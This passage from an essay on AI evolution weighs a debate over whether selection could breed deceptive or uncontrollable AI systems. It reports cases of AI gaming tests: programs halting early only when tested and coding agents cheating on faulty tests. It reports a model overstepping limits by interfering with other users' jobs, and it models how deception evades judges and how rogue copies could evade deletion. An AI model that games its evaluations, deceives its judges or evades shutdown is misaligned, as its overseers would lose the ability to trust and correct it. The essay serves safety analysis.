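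A difference that may matter more is that passengers hear about plane crashes, while someone who takes bad advice from an AI system may never find out it was bad. Markets can reward safety only to the extent that buyers notice danger. El and Zou's results fit this pattern, since their models usually produced more harmful content after being trained to win over an audience. However, their experiment had no evolving population.

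A market experiment could test this. Two groups of buyers would choose among agents, and copies of the best-selling agents would replace the others. One group would later learn which of the agents' claims were false. If dishonesty spread only among agents sold to the uninformed group, the cause would be the buyers' ignorance, not competition itself.

### Deception without a motive

An intelligent system might pretend to be docile so that its developers keep copying it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness the argument is supposed to prove, because only an already selfish system has a reason to hide its selfishness. They add that in a Darwinian account, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing it and selecting against it.

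But deception can evolve without a motive. Some of Cicala and colleagues' machine-code programs halted early only when tested. They had no goals, but this behaviour gave them more chances to reproduce. Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce this kind of deception.

Selection could also make AI systems selfish under human control. In Harris's model, each program designs its own descendants, and people decide how much computing power those descendants get. Fitness may not rise, because a program might design a worse successor, which might then design an even worse one. Harris proved that the population will concentrate on the highest fitness it can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself. If people judge the programs, and deceiving the judges adds to the score a program earns through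 real ability, the population ends up both capable and deceptive.

Suppose judges give a capable program 10 units of computing power, but give 13 to an equally capable one that exaggerates its results, and programs are copied in proportion to the computing power they receive. If one program in a thousand exaggerates at first, exaggerators will be the majority after 27 generations. Imperfect judges can prevent this by giving nothing to the programs they catch, as long as they catch exaggeration more than 23 percent of the time. But a subtler exaggerator that they catch only 10 percent of the time would average 11.7 units and spread.

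Judges therefore have to improve as deception does. In simulations by Eicher (2026), only the combination of better evaluators, adaptive tests and mutation significantly reduced deception without a loss of alignment. Boudry thinks AI companies are already keeping up, because they retrain models that deceive people. To check, researchers could compare successive versions of a model on deception tests that its developers had never seen. If deception fell only on the tests that the developers use, the developers would be selecting for models that pass those tests.

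Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgement. That would remove the reward for misleading the judges, but not the reward for exploiting flaws in the task. Vaid's coding agents, for example, cheated on faulty tests without having to persuade anyone.

### Intelligence and control

In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. As Boudry summarises the objection, farmers selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect human control over the animals. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which does affect control, because control depends on the gap in ability between people and the systems. This contrast leaves out docility, which breeders also selected for and which affects control.

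The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, also gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. Evolving AI could therefore be dangerous long before it matched human ability. The virus manipulates its hosts because doing so helps it spread, which suggests that intelligence isn't what makes a replicator harmful.

Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. People have selected them for ability for decades, and they now far outplay any grandmaster, yet they are as easy to control as ever. This is good evidence that ability doesn't bring a desire for power. It is weaker evidence about agents with tools, since a chess program can only choose moves.

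The office experiments of Paliskara and colleagues are closer to the case in dispute. Claude Opus 5 managed the shared token budget better than Claude Sonnet 5 and never interfered with other users' jobs, while Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Greater ability did not bring more interference, but with only two models, the difference may come from how the company trained them rather than from ability.

A better test would start from a single model and select its descendants only for performance on ordinary tasks. After each generation, researchers would measure how often the descendants exceeded their permissions or evaded a shutdown, and compare these lineages with others copied at random. If evasion rose with ability even where evasion didn't help with the tasks, selection for intelligence would be weakening control.

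### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues also argue that the comparison with breeding assumes central control. They think selection among AI systems resembles ecology more than farming. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement, and attackers for the ability to break into computers.

Boudry replies that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Thousands of people with different preferences produced medieval crops and dog breeds, often without a conscious plan. Differing preferences should also make it less likely that all AI systems develop in the same direction. If someone breeds an AI system to be addictive, the harm comes from that person's aims, as it does when a tobacco company designs a cigarette.

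Breeders with different preferences can still converge on the same trait if it benefits all of them. In the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated, users who told their agents to be selfish came to make up most of the population, and the groups earned little. This was breeding by Boudry's definition, because no agent copied itself.

But the agents were selfish on their users' behalf. They did what they were told, and the conflict was between their users' interests. Domesticated AI systems could harm one another in this way while fully obeying their owners, so the result supports Hendrycks's fear of conflict among AI systems more than the fear that they will turn against their owners.

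The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step toward the ecosystem scenario because the agents also improve their own ability to write code. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. If the criterion is who sets the conditions for reproduction, Boudry is right. To settle the question for public models in general, researchers would have to trace where copies come from and find out how many appeared without anyone deciding to make them.

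### Imperfect containment

Müller and colleagues warn that if AI systems started to spread without permission, any imperfect attempt to control them would select for systems that evade it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, and notes that after centuries of effort humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

Smallpox disappeared even though vaccination never reached everyone. Whether resistance evolves depends on how many copies a replicator makes before it dies out. Suppose 1,000 rogue programs each make three working copies and then stop. One copy in a million is resistant, meaning that defenders delete it and its descendants only 20 percent of the time.

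| | Defenders delete 50% of ordinary copies | Defenders delete 90% of ordinary copies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving copies per ordinary program | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Surviving copies per resistant program | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Advantage of resistance | 1.6-fold | 8-fold |
| Ordinary copies ever made | No limit | About 4,300 |

Stricter control makes resistance a much greater advantage, as the warning implies, but leaves far fewer copies in which it could appear. If control deletes 50 percent of the copies, the programs still make more than a million within 13 generations, so resistance is likely to arise. If it deletes 90 percent, they die out with only about a 0.4 percent chance of producing resistance. Control therefore has to start early and delete enough copies to shrink the population, which in this example means more than two thirds.

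This calculation could be wrong if capable AI systems design their own resistance. If one copy in a thousand succeeded, about four of 4,300 copies would be resistant.

Existing experiments show that whether a control works can depend on the variants available. Some hosts in Tierra evolved resistance to parasites, but Hintze's small language models died out when exact copies could not reproduce, because random mutation produced too few working variants. To test the warning on more capable systems, researchers could delete different fractions of the copies in a sealed network and check whether the survivors' descendants become harder to find.

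Boudry expects an arms race without a final winner. People have fought malware for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Neither comparison is very reassuring. People wrote nearly all the malware, so its history is weak evidence about programs that adapt by themselves. Parasites die out when hosts become scarce, but an AI system that needed computers and not people would not be limited by a shortage of people. It would be more like a competitor, and competitors can drive other species to extinction. Boudry mentions that humans did this to several large animals, but expects feral AI to face equally capable domesticated AI systems that help hunt it down.

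### Rare failures and precaution

Boudry published a shorter version of these criticisms in July 2026. In reply, Müller and colleagues wrote that even breeding under full human control can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, there is a 90 percent chance that 100,000 tests will find nothing wrong. A billion uses would produce about 1,000 disastrous failures. In a related result, Harris found that if there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, catastrophes can occur even when AI systems reach the highest possible fitness.

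In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders have always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a dangerous dog can hurt only the people near it. Copies of a model are identical, so a flaw that testers miss is present in all of them. Testers could estimate what share of flaws they miss by having colleagues hide rare faults in a model and counting how many the tests find.

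Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they want regulators to plan for the worst case that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. Opposition to nuclear power led to many deaths from air pollution, and several countries suspended a COVID vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. But Boudry accepts that a stricter rule may be reasonable for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

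No experiment can settle how much caution is right, but particular measures can be compared by the benefits that would be lost. Stopping AI development would sacrifice large benefits, while banning the release of agents that copy themselves without permission would sacrifice very little, because hardly any useful product needs to copy itself this way.

### Control over reproduction

Both sides of the exchange support such a ban. Boudry and Friederich write that humans must always control which AI systems get copied and distributed. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues go further and want this control to be centralised and absolute. Such control would be hard to achieve for models whose weights are already public.

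Besides control of reproduction, Hendrycks recommends better training objectives, constraints inside AI systems, and institutions that reward cooperation, in the hope that each measure will prevent some problems that the others don't. International coordination could also weaken the competition that drives selection.

To enforce any of this, regulators must be able to recognise a system that can evolve. Rana and Singh propose assessing the whole agent system, including its tools and memory, for five properties:

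- It can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions.
- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting its own instructions or merging with another model.
- Something selects among the variants, such as profit, user engagement or success at avoiding detection.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computing account.

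By this assessment, the simulated arithmetic market was evolving, because it had inheritance, variation and selection, but it was contained, because its agents couldn't copy themselves or reach the outside world. A commercial agent with a wallet and a cloud account might have all five properties, even with a less capable model.

Rana and Singh propose releasing powerful agents only under explicit limits. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Every variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and before release, developers would test whether the agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

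Most of these limits are prohibitions. Developers could add a measurement by counting how many working copies an agent in a sealed network makes on average without anyone's approval. If the average is above one, a population of such agents can grow by itself. An average below one would be reassuring only for that version and that network, since a later variant or cheaper computing could raise it.

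Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model merges. If the records included results from deception tests, researchers could see whether deceptive variants leave more descendants than honest ones, and whether retraining offsets any such advantage.
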